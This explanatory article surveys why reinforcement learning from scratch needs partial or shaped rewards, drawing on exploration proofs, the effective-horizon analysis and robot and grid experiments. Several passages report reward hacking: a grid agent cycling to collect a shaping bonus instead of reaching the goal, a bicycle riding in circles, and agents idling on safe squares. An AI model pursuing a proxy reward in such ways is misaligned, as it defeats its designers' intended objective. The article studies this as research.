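# Partial and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning from scratch: why they are needed and why agents exploit them

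## Reinforcement learning from a blank slate, and the rewards it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent tries an action and receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with better results become more likely, without anyone showing it the right answer. Researchers have used the method to train programs to play board games and video games and to control robots. The designer uses the reward to specify the goal, so what the agent learns depends heavily on how the designer writes the reward.

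### A small task

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, includes a grid task small enough to work through by hand. The grid has 20 rows and 20 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves one square up, down, left or right on each step. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The goal is the bottom right corner, and the shortest route there takes 38 steps. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 10,000 steps.

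On each step, the agent receives the *state*, here its row and column, and picks an *action*, here one of the four moves. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. If these depend only on the current state and action, the task is a *Markov decision process*, which most of the field's theory assumes.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a table with one entry per square or a neural network with millions of parameters. It can specify a single action or give each action a probability.

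Training aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, and not just the next reward. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Harutyunyan and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 on the grid. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, the 38-step route has a return of 0.99³⁷, about 0.69, while a route of 1,000 steps has a return of about 0.00004. Without discounting, both routes would have a return of 1, so the agent would have no incentive to take the shorter one. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on the field includes an exercise in which a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping a maze, does not discount, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping.

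The *horizon* is the number of steps in an episode. On the grid it is at least 38 and at most 10,000.

Many algorithms also keep estimates of future return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the agent follows its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. Under the best policy for the goal-only reward, moving right from the start has a Q-value of 0.689, and moving up has a Q-value of 0.683, because bumping the wall wastes one step. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can simply take the highest-valued action everywhere. To learn them, the algorithm applies a small correction after each step:

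Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small step size, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action. The update moves the old estimate slightly toward the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for what comes next.

### What a blank start means

A *tabula rasa* ("blank slate") agent starts with random parameters and has no demonstrations, pretraining or built-in knowledge of the task. In a task as small as the grid, setting every Q-value to zero has the same effect, because all four moves tie and the algorithm picks among them at random. While the reward and all the estimates are 0, the bracket in the correction rule is also 0, so the estimates don't change. The agent therefore keeps moving at random until it receives its first reward.

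A neural network with random parameters starts with arbitrary preferences rather than ties, and these may send the agent into the same wall for a whole episode. Designers therefore add noise. Harutyunyan and colleagues used a common method, *ε-greedy* selection, in which the agent makes a random move a fixed fraction of the time (one step in ten, in their case) and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate. *Random exploration* means finding out what actions do by choosing them at random or by adding random noise to the current policy.

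Random exploration is enough on the grid. A random walk from corner to corner takes about 3,100 steps on average, so most episodes reach the goal before the cut-off. Random exploration may not be enough for larger tasks. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, points out that in complex problems an initial random policy can have a vanishingly small probability of reaching the goal. Convergence theorems are little help here, since they guarantee only that the agent will learn the right behaviour eventually.

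### Four rewards for the same grid

A designer who wants the agent in the bottom right corner could write any of these:

| Reward | What a step pays | Best behaviour under it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | Take a shortest route |
| Dense | Minus the number of steps still needed, divided by 38 | Take a shortest route |
| Partial | 0.5 on first entering the right half, 0.5 on first entering the lower half, 1 for the goal | Take a shortest route |
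| Shaped | 1 for reaching the goal, plus 1 for every step that takes the agent right or down | Never reach the goal |

"Sparse" and "dense" describe how often a reward differs from zero. A partial reward is given for one stage or component of the task, while a shaped reward is the task's own reward plus extra terms to guide learning. These labels overlap. The partial reward in the table is still fairly sparse, since it is nonzero at most three times per episode, and the shaped one is dense.

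The dense reward works because the grid is open. If the designer put a wall beside the goal and the way around it were long, an agent one square from the goal could lose less reward by bumping against the wall than by taking the detour. The best policy would then be to stay there. A dense reward can also fail to guide the agent. For example, a penalty of 1 for every step is nonzero everywhere but the same in every direction.

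The agent gets the partial reward only the first time it crosses the middle line. Without this limit, it could step back and forth across the line and collect half a point every second step. The limit also means that the state has to include a record of which rewards the agent has already received. If the state were only the agent's row and column, the same step could earn different rewards on different visits, and the task would not be a Markov decision process.

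The shaped reward can make an agent avoid the goal, even though right and down are the correct directions. An agent in the square just left of the goal gets a reward of 2 for stepping right, which ends the episode. If it instead steps left and then right again, over and over, it gets a reward of 1 every second step, for a discounted total of about 49.7. The designer would have to raise the goal reward from 1 to about 49 before finishing became the better choice.

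Harutyunyan and colleagues ran this experiment, with 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each and a bonus of 1 for moving right or down. The agent with the bonus got worse during training because it found a cycle that collected the bonus and stopped pursuing the goal. They had built the grid as a minimal version of an earlier case, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles. When they gave the same hint through *potential-based shaping*, where the added reward is the discounted change in a score attached to each state, the agent learned much faster than it did from the goal reward alone.

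The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, which here is an agent that gets to the corner. The shaped reward is a *proxy reward*, a training reward that differs from the intended objective. *Reward hacking*, or "exploiting a reward", means earning a high proxy reward without achieving the intended objective.

Reinforcement learning also uses "exploitation" to mean taking the action that looks best on current estimates, as opposed to exploring. An ε-greedy agent with the setting above exploits in that sense on nine steps out of ten, which is not a fault. From here on, to exploit a reward means to hack it.

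### Finding a reward, and knowing what earned it

Sparse reward causes two problems that are easy to confuse. The agent may never reach the reward (*exploration*), or it may reach the reward but have no indication of which earlier actions were responsible (*credit assignment*).

The grid illustrates credit assignment well because the agent does find the goal there. Its first success might come after 3,000 steps of wandering, most of them useless. Because all estimates start at zero, the correction rule then raises only the estimate for the last step. If the agent then took the same shortest route in every episode, each further success would raise the estimate for a move one step earlier, and the estimate for the first move would stay at zero until the 38th success. Algorithms can shorten this process by keeping a fading record of recent moves (an *eligibility trace*) and crediting all of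 them when a reward arrives, although some of the credit then goes to moves that didn't help reach the goal.

A task can pose one of these problems without much of the other. If a safe opens to a six-digit code and typing the whole code counts as one action, credit assignment is trivial, since only one action could have earned the reward, but there are a million codes to search. Chess is closer to the reverse. Every finished game has a result, so an agent that plays against itself gets plenty of results, but each comes after dozens of moves and the agent has to work out which ones mattered. *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) calls chess a good example of a large problem with scarce feedback.

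Added rewards can help with both. An agent can stumble on a reward for partial progress more easily than on the goal. As Martin notes, such a reward also makes it easier to pass reward back to earlier actions, because it comes sooner after the action that earned it. So an experiment in which extra rewards speed up learning does not establish that the agent would have failed to find the goal without them. It might have found the goal but learned from it slowly.

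### Where "shaping" comes from, and the case against it

Animal trainers were rewarding partial progress before reinforcement learning algorithms existed. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. After waiting a long time for a swipe to reward, they began to reward anything that resembled one, at first just looking at the ball. Within minutes the bird was bouncing the ball off the walls of the box. Skinner called the method shaping, and robot researchers took up the word in the 1990s. *Robot Shaping* (Dorigo and Colombetti, 1994) used reinforcement learning to shape simulated and real robots toward a behaviour chosen in advance. *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's review of their later book, traces both "shaping" and the vocabulary of "reinforcement" to Skinner. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*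 (Mataric, 1994) treated shaping as designing a richer reward function. Mataric's robots gathered pucks and carried them home. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) describes giving them a separate reward for each of several goals, along with "progress estimators" that rewarded or penalised them according to their measurable progress toward a particular goal.

Reinforcement learning borrowed shaping from Skinner but dropped his practice of raising the standard as the animal improved. Once the pigeon could do better, he stopped rewarding it for glancing at the ball. A shaping term usually stays in the reward function throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting reward from it.

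Sutton and Barto advise against putting this kind of hint in the reward. They say the designer should use reward to specify what the agent should achieve and put knowledge of how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. In their example, again from chess, an agent that earns reward for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Mataric took nearly the opposite view. She argued that noisy, complex environments require the designer's knowledge of the task, and she built that knowledge into the reward.

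The textbook is less strict than its rule suggests. Its own examples include a walking robot that earns reward on every time step in proportion to its forward motion. It says that getting an agent to a distant goal even once can be daunting, and it recommends Skinner's kind of shaping, in which the designer starts with a reward the agent can already reach and changes it in stages into the real one. Its main advice, to put knowledge of the task into the initial policy, cannot be applied to a tabula rasa agent, which by definition starts without such knowledge. A designer who starts from a blank slate and keeps every hint out of the reward must rely on exploration to find the sparse reward.

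### Three claims

The argument for expecting trouble from such agents has three parts:

1. When the goal is distant or complex, random exploration will practically never reach it, so designers have to add partial or shaped rewards.
2. Those added rewards are hard to write well.
3. An agent that maximises them will often collect them without doing the task.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. How long random exploration takes can partly be proved, but whether designers have to use partial or shaped rewards also depends on whether they have a better way of exploring. Researchers can study how hard rewards are to write by watching or asking the people who write them. The grid example already shows, with a few lines of arithmetic, that agents can exploit these rewards. How often they do so in practice is much harder to measure, because people write up the striking cases and seldom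 count the rewards that worked.

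## Proofs about how long random exploration takes to reach a distant goal

Suppose a lock opens to only one sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. In each episode, the agent makes all 20 choices and earns a reward of 1 if every choice is correct and 0 otherwise. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds once in that many episodes on average.

Suppose the designer also gives a reward after each correct block of five choices. A random agent gets the first block right about once in 32 episodes. If it learns each block before moving on to the next, it needs about 4 × 32 = 128 episodes to open the lock. Without the block rewards, it has to guess all four blocks in the same episode, which takes about 32 × 32 × 32 × 32, or roughly one million, episodes.

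The figure of 128 holds only if the agent learns a whole block from one success. The correction rule in the previous section passes credit back only one step per success, so after the first success the agent still has to guess four choices, then three, and so on. That takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62 episodes per block, or 248 for the lock. Learning one step at a time also doubles the figure for the lock without block rewards, to about 2.1 million, so the advantage of block rewards hardly changes. A more serious limitation is that the designer must be able to recognise a correct block, not just check whether the lock has opened.

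### Three corridors of the same length

A goal 20 steps away is not always this hard to find. Suppose the agent is in a corridor, 20 steps from the far end, and moves at random. From the first square it can only go forward. What happens on the other squares makes an enormous difference:

| Corridor | Moves available on each square | Average steps to cross n squares | For n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
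| Balanced | One forward, one back | n² | 400 |
| Quicksand | One forward, two back | 4(2ⁿ − 1) − 3n | About 4.2 million |
| Reset | One forward, one to the start | 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 | About 1.6 million |

The names "quicksand" and "reset" come from Koenig's 1997 thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, which uses both kinds of corridor to show how badly random walks can do. In the reset corridor, every mistake sends the agent back to the start. The quicksand corridor is more surprising, because a mistake there sets the agent back only one step, as in the balanced corridor. But two moves in three are mistakes, so the agent drifts backwards and needs an exponentially unlikely run of luck to reach the end.

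Random exploration has trouble when mistakes outnumber correct moves or undo a lot of progress, so distance alone is not the obstacle. The open grid in the previous section has neither problem, which is why random exploration is enough there.

### Hard for random exploration, or hard for everyone

The lock is close to the worst case for any learning algorithm. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, defined sample complexity as the number of steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of returning the best policy. They proved that, with A actions and a horizon of T steps, some algorithm can solve every deterministic task within

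T × ⌈A^T / 2⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They also proved that for every algorithm there is a deterministic task that needs almost exactly this many, T × (⌈A^T / 2⌉ − 1).

For the 20-choice lock, this comes to 524,288 episodes, or about 10.5 million steps. The algorithm that achieves this tries each sequence once, and has an even chance of having found the right one after half the list. No order is better than another, because each failure rules out only the sequence tried.

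The lower bound applies to both sophisticated and random exploration. If a task is like the lock, the designer has to give the agent some information, through the reward or in some other way.

The reset corridor is different, because the agent can see which square it is on. When it lands back at the start, it learns that its last move was wrong. An agent that remembers this and never repeats a wrong move needs at most 229 steps, even if it always tries the wrong move first. The 1.6 million steps in the table result from exploring at random, so a designer could avoid them with a better exploration method, without changing the reward.

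### Why following the gradient does not help

*Policy-gradient* methods compute the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise the expected return fastest, and take a small step that way. They therefore seem suited to picking up a weak learning signal before the agent first reaches the goal.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that in some tasks this pull is exponentially weak. Their example is a chain of n + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. There are four actions, of which one leads towards the reward. They assume that the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the useful action less than 1/4 in every state. The size of the gradient is then at most

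(1/3)^(n/4).

The same limit applies to higher derivatives, up to an order of about n / log n. With n = 1,000, the gradient and second derivative are both smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the policy's expected return is at least 125 below the best possible.

The reason is visible in the formula for the gradient. When the policy is a table of probabilities π(a|s), the effect of changing one entry is

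∂V / ∂π(a|s) = d(s) × Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where d(s) is the discounted fraction of time that the agent spends in state s. Near the reward, Q is large but the agent almost never visits, so d is tiny. Near the start, the agent visits often but has almost no chance of reaching the reward from there, so Q is tiny. The product is small everywhere.

This result is about the exact gradient, so averaging over more episodes, or even computing the gradient perfectly, would not give the algorithm a usable direction. In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from episodes, and the estimate is zero if none of them reaches the reward. The gradient is also tiny when the policy is already nearly optimal, so its size cannot distinguish success from total failure.

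Agarwal and colleagues limit the claim to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient. Older algorithms that explore systematically, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the same chain in polynomial time. The paper also shows that a simple policy gradient method gets close to the best policy in a polynomial number of updates if episodes begin in a good spread of states, including those that the best policy would visit. So a designer who can start episodes partway along the chain, as is often possible in a simulator, has an alternative to adding rewards.

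### Charging the agent for every move

A much simpler change can also remove the exponential search time. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, found that unbiased search can be expected to take time "moderately exponential" in the number of states, and studied cooperation as a way to reduce it. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the learning algorithm avoids exponential time without cooperation if the agent is penalized for each action or its value estimates start at a different number.

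They studied Q-learning, which uses the correction rule from the previous section with the best next action in place of the one the agent actually takes. In a deterministic task the step size can be 1, so the rule becomes

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

If all estimates start at 0 and only the goal gives a reward, the agent keeps no record of where it has been and moves at random until it reaches the goal, as on the grid.

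Now suppose each action gives a reward of −1. When the agent first tries an action, that action's estimate falls from 0 to −1, while the untried actions in that state stay at 0. On its next visit, the agent picks one of the untried actions. The effect also spreads between states, because each estimate includes the best estimate in the next state. Estimates therefore fall throughout a region that the agent has searched thoroughly, and the agent moves towards places it has searched less.

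The other fix works in the same way. If the goal pays 1 and every estimate outside the goal also starts at 1, the first update lowers an estimate from 1 to γ. Every action therefore starts with the highest possible estimate, which falls when the agent tries it. Koenig proves that agents using the two fixes take the same actions until they first reach the goal, if they break ties the same way.

With either change, the number of steps to reach the goal grows at most as n³, where n is now the number of states. The reset corridor has 21 states, so n³ is 9,261. The proof limits only how fast the number of steps grows and doesn't give an exact count, but 9,261 is far below 1.6 million.

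No algorithm that starts without a map can improve on the cubic growth rate in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, give an example in which each state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries all the backward actions first and has to retrace its path each time. With n states, it can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,540 for 21 states, whatever algorithm it uses. Remembering a map helps in some other tasks. In one 101-state task from the paper, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that plans its route on a map needs at most 3,974.

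This weakens the case for added rewards. The penalty for each action works by making the agent remember what it has tried, without indicating where the goal is. A designer may therefore not need to reward partial progress in a small task with visible states.

The result has two important limits. First, n counts states, and a task can have very many of them. If the lock's state is the list of choices made so far, a 20-choice lock has about two million states, and a bound polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of choices. Second, the proof covers only deterministic tasks. When outcomes are partly random, early bad luck can make a good action look worse than it is, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. Koenig also notes that in some random tasks even a perfect agent needs exponentially many steps to reach the goal, so no change to the learning method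 could help.

### How typical the worst case is

In the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound for learning to play the first 50 steps optimally is about 10²⁵ training steps. Two standard algorithms that used random exploration learned to do so in under 1.5 million steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran two algorithms on 155 deterministic tasks to find out why random exploration so often does better than the theory predicts. The algorithms were PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, and DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function. The tasks came from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 MiniGrid worlds, which are small grids with obstacles and objects. For each task, the researchers used a program to list every reachable state, up to tens of millions, so that they could calculate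 the true Q-values. To keep this feasible, they shortened some tasks, and the horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps.

Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 tasks and DQN in 117. At least one of them succeeded in 119 tasks, and neither did in the other 36.

The researchers then calculated the Q-function of a policy that acts at random, which is the average return from taking a given action and then acting randomly. In 104 tasks, about two thirds of them, always choosing the action with the highest value was already optimal.

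| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-function? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

In these tasks, a good move is one that raises the reward an agent can expect if it acts randomly afterwards. PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it.

The property alone does not make a task easy, because the lock has it too. A random agent has a 1 in 524,288 chance of opening the lock after a correct first choice and no chance after a wrong one. Acting greedily on these values would open the lock, but the agent would need around half a million episodes to detect the difference between them. A useful measure of difficulty has to include the number of episodes needed to estimate the values.

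Laidlaw and colleagues built such a measure from a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy). It chooses one action at a time:

1. From the current step, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that repeat the actions already chosen, play the sequence and then act at random.
3. Average the returns, and keep the first action of the best sequence.
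4. Move on to the next step and repeat.

This takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. If m_k is the smallest number of episodes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy, the *effective horizon* is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and GORP needs T² × A^H steps. The effective horizon therefore takes the place of the real horizon in the exponent. Roughly, it is how far ahead an algorithm has to search exhaustively before random play is good enough to judge the rest.

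For the lock, H is about as large as T, so nothing improves. If every correct choice earns 1 point, H becomes small and barely depends on T. H stays small even if the agent receives all those points at the end of the episode. Suppose a 20-choice lock gives a single reward at the end, equal to the number of correct choices. A random sequence gets 10 right on average, and a correct first choice raises the average by 1 compared with a wrong one. A few dozen random episodes for each option are enough to detect that difference. The original lock is hard because it gives no reward for partly correct sequences, and the delay matters much less, at least for this algorithm.

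In the Freeway task, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2, while the real horizon is 50. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, which is still over a hundred times too high but far closer than the worst-case bound of 10²⁵. Across the tasks that each algorithm solved, the new bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO took and 0.74 with the number DQN took. For the worst-case bound, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. The two algorithms' step counts had a correlation of 0.77, so the new bound predicted each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count did.

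These numbers do not show that most tasks a designer might want to set are easy. Researchers keep the benchmarks that algorithms can make progress on, and most Atari games award points for small achievements, so their designers have already done some of the reward design. The benchmark tasks also have short horizons. Calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the task's states, so a designer cannot use it to find out whether random exploration will be enough for a new task.

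### Predicting what shaping will do

The effective horizon depends on the reward, so it should predict how much an added reward helps. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 77 versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks with potential-based shaping. For each version, they compared the predicted change in the number of training steps with the actual change.

The effective horizon's correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Another measure, the *effective planning window*, is the number of steps ahead an algorithm must look if it ignores all later rewards. Its correlation was lower for PPO, at 0.20, but twice as high for DQN, at 0.70. The paper describes the effective horizon as accurate for both algorithms, which seems overstated.

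The effective horizon's predictions of how shaping would change training time were off by a median factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Bounds that ignore the reward always predict no change, yet they were off by median factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. The median shaped version therefore changed PPO's training time by a factor of 1.3 in one direction or the other. Partial rewards can save a factor of thousands, as in the lock example, but these shaping terms usually made a modest difference.

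### Tasks with an element of chance

GORP memorises a sequence of actions, which works only if the same actions always have the same results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to tasks with random outcomes in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They gave the same 155 tasks a 25% chance on each step that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95% of the best return.

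Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it fits a neural network to the results instead of averaging over repeated visits to the same state. This lets it estimate values for states it has never seen. SQIRL also found an optimal policy 85% of the time in the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, but never in the tasks where both failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues report that PPO solved 98 tasks, DQN 78, SQIRL 77 and GORP 29. The gap between SQIRL and GORP suggests that a network's ability to generalise matters a great deal when outcomes are random. But generalisation does not remove the exploration problem, since SQIRL's proven sample complexity is still exponential in a version of the effective horizon. SQIRL also fails on some tasks that PPO or DQN can solve, so the theory does not yet explain everything these algorithms do.

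### How a hint shrinks the search

Systematic exploration avoids the exponential time of random walks, but in the worst case it still has to visit every state. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of this exploration a designer can save by shaping the reward.

Their hint is a rough value function Ṽ(s), a guess at the best return available from each state. The guess can be wrong, but the true best value V\*(s) must satisfy

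V\*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s)

for some number β of at least 1. The hint therefore puts a ceiling on what each state could be worth, and a smaller β means a tighter ceiling.

UCBVI-Shaped adds the hint, Ṽ, to UCBVI, an algorithm that gives each action a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried it. UCBVI-Shaped scales this bonus by Ṽ, so that the agent explores unpromising states less, and caps its value estimates at βṼ.

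The ceiling allows the algorithm to rule out states. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and has 30 steps. The goal is 10 steps to the left and gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays there, so the best possible return is 20. A step to the right wastes two steps, one going and one coming back, which reduces the best possible return to 18. If the hint is exact and β is 1, the algorithm can discover that going right is a mistake without exploring the right-hand side.

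If β is 1.5, the ceiling after a step to the right is 27, which is more than 20, so the agent cannot rule out that step. The cut-off comes eight squares to the right of the start, where the best return is 4 and the ceiling for going one square further is 3, so the agent can safely ignore everything beyond that point. If β is 1.2, the cut-off comes after five squares.

In general, the algorithm can discard an action whose ceiling is below the state's true best value. If the gap is Δ, this takes on the order of (βM/Δ)² tries, where M is the largest value of Ṽ. The algorithm also stops visiting any state that the agent can reach only through discarded actions.

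Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit with *regret*, the total return that the agent loses over K episodes by not having followed the best policy from the start. Leaving out constants, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most

T β M √(S_Δ A K L) + β² M² √(T E_Δ) L × min( √(S A)/Δ , β M √(T E_Δ)/Δ² ).

Here S is the number of states, S_Δ is the number left after pruning, E_Δ is the number of state-action pairs on the edge of the pruned region, and L is a logarithmic factor. The bound holds for the Δ that makes it smallest.

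The first term dominates in a long run, because it grows with √K while the second grows only logarithmically. It depends on S_Δ, not S, so the pruned states add to the regret only while the agent is learning to avoid them. If the hint rules out half the states, the agent needs about half as many episodes to reach the same average regret. The factor βM also replaces a second factor of T in the standard bound. In the corridor example, M is 20 and T is 30, so this replacement lowers the bound when β is 1 but no longer does when β reaches 1.5.

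Simulations in small mazes agreed with the analysis. UCBVI-Shaped usually learned fastest, and the ceiling contributed more than the scaled bonus. The hint helped a lot in a corridor with a useless second half and much less in one where every path led towards the goal, because there was little to prune. Moderate errors in the hint did little harm in open grids but slowed learning noticeably in corridors.

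The theorem is good evidence that hints help even an agent that explores well, but weaker evidence about shaped rewards as designers normally use them. UCBVI-Shaped uses the hint in a bonus that fades and in a ceiling on estimates. It never adds the hint permanently to the reward, so the agent cannot keep collecting it as the agent on the grid did. The guarantee also depends on the ceiling being high enough everywhere. If the designer underestimates the value of a state on the best route, the algorithm may prune that route. In the simulations, the researchers made their hints by distorting the true value function, which they could calculate because the mazes were small, whereas a designer with a new task has to guess it.

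## Experiments that compare training with and without intermediate rewards

Random exploration has been proven to take exponentially long on some tasks, but the proofs don't show whether a particular robot task or video game is one of them. Researchers can test that by training the same agent on the same task and changing only the reward.

### Four rewards for stacking a brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. On each step, the agent set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. It started with random parameters and explored by adding noise to its actions. The researchers trained ten agents on each of four rewards. Each row of the table adds something to the row above:

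| Reward | What it pays for | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 when the bricks are stacked | Nothing useful |
| Grasp | Also 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Also 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick | To grasp, much sooner, but not to stack |
| Full composite | Also amounts that rise smoothly as the fingers near the first brick and as the held brick nears the second | The whole task |

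Agents with the full composite reward learned to stack in under 10 million steps, which would take 16 real robots less than 10 hours. The two rewards in the middle helped only with the stages they covered. With these rewards, an agent that could grasp still had to find a successful stack by adding noise to its movements, and it didn't. A designer who uses partial rewards therefore has to reward every step that the agent cannot find through random exploration. Popov and colleagues also warn that small mistakes in these rewards can ruin the result. With one faulty version, the arm learned to flip the brick.

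The sparse reward alone was enough for the agent to learn to grasp a brick, or to stack one that started in its gripper. Random exploration could complete either half of the task, but not both together, as with the blocks of the 20-choice lock.

Popov and colleagues then changed where the episodes began. Starting some of them with the brick already in the gripper let some agents with the grasp reward learn the full task, but agents with only the sparse reward still failed. When episodes instead started at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, all ten agents learned from the sparse reward alone within 1 million steps. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that a good spread of starting states can replace a guiding reward. But this approach requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task, so the designer's knowledge enters through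 the starting states instead of the reward.

### Stage rewards with newer algorithms

Stage rewards can still help recent algorithms. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the results of actions and use the predictions to plan. The tests used ManiSkill3, a set of simulated robot tasks that includes stacking cubes and inserting pegs. One algorithm, DEMO³, had an average success rate of 54.8% with a sparse reward and 74.0% with a reward that increases at each hand-defined stage. TD-MPC2, which had neither stage rewards nor demonstrations, never succeeded.

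Li and colleagues' own algorithm, SLOPE, reached 92.0% with the sparse reward. It uses potential-based shaping, where the potential of a state is the agent's current estimate of the best return available from there. Moving to a state with a higher estimate therefore earns an immediate reward. In a small grid example, this shaped reward is at first high only near the goal, and it spreads back towards the start as training continues. So the method is very good at passing information from a success back to earlier states. It gives the agent less guidance before the first success, although it also biases the estimates upwards to encourage exploration.

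Demonstrations solved much of that early problem in the main experiments. SLOPE and DEMO³ received between 5 and 100 demonstrations per ManiSkill3 task. The researchers had made these by training another agent on dense rewards. Because intermediate rewards had already shaped the demonstrations, the 92.0% result does not show that a robot can learn without such rewards from start to finish. When Li and colleagues ran SLOPE without demonstrations, it still learned from sparse rewards in tasks where TD-MPC2 stayed near zero.

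SLOPE did significantly better when the researchers added stage rewards, so these rewards may be worth using even with an algorithm that can learn without them.

### Frequent rewards that do not help

Denser rewards are not always better. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tests this with a grid that the agent has to cross along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back. The path stays the same throughout the episode, so an agent that remembers which squares were safe can find it by trial and error.

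The researchers trained six kinds of neural network, five with some form of memory, for 20 million steps. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. The "progress" reward adds 0.1 for each step forward along the path. The "old squares" reward comes about as often, but for returning to squares the agent has already visited. The last column shows training with only the goal reward and E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the same episode.

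| Network | Goal only | Progress | Old squares | Goal and novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16% | 75% | 7% | 56% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 67% | 2% | 63% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 44% | 2% | 34% |
| GRU | 14% | 31% | 3% | 18% |
| LSTM | 14% | 26% | 6% | 17% |
| No memory | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The progress reward helped every network that had a memory, but by very different amounts. The reward for old squares was harmful, even though an agent that spent all 128 steps of an episode collecting it would earn at most 0.1, compared with 1 for crossing the grid. Crossing was still the optimal policy, but the agents found the small reward long before they could reliably find the large one.

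A fourth reward penalized the agent by 1/128 for each step off the path. This doesn't change the optimal policy either, because an agent that follows the path is never penalized. Yet all six networks ended with a success rate of 0%. They had learned to stay on familiar, safe squares until time ran out. Koenig and Simmons found that a penalty can speed up exploration, but their penalty applied to every action, so the agent couldn't avoid it by staying in familiar places.

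### Paying the agent for novelty

In the last column of the table, GatedDeltaNet gained 46 percentage points from the novelty bonus, which contains no information about the path, compared with 50 from the progress reward. LSTM gained only 3 points from the bonus, compared with 12 from the progress reward. A novelty bonus is still an added reward, but the designer can write it without working out the stages of the task.

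Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced one of the best-known versions, usually shortened to RND. It works as follows:

1. A neural network with fixed random parameters converts each observation into a list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the observations that the agent encounters.
3. The agent receives the second network's prediction error as a bonus, on top of the task's own reward.
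4. The error shrinks for familiar observations, so the agent earns more by going somewhere new.

The standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and carry it back to a locked door just to leave the first room. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) reports that DQN never scored above zero. RND scored about 11,000 points, more than twice an amateur's score and roughly enough to finish the first level. Burda and colleagues described it as the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

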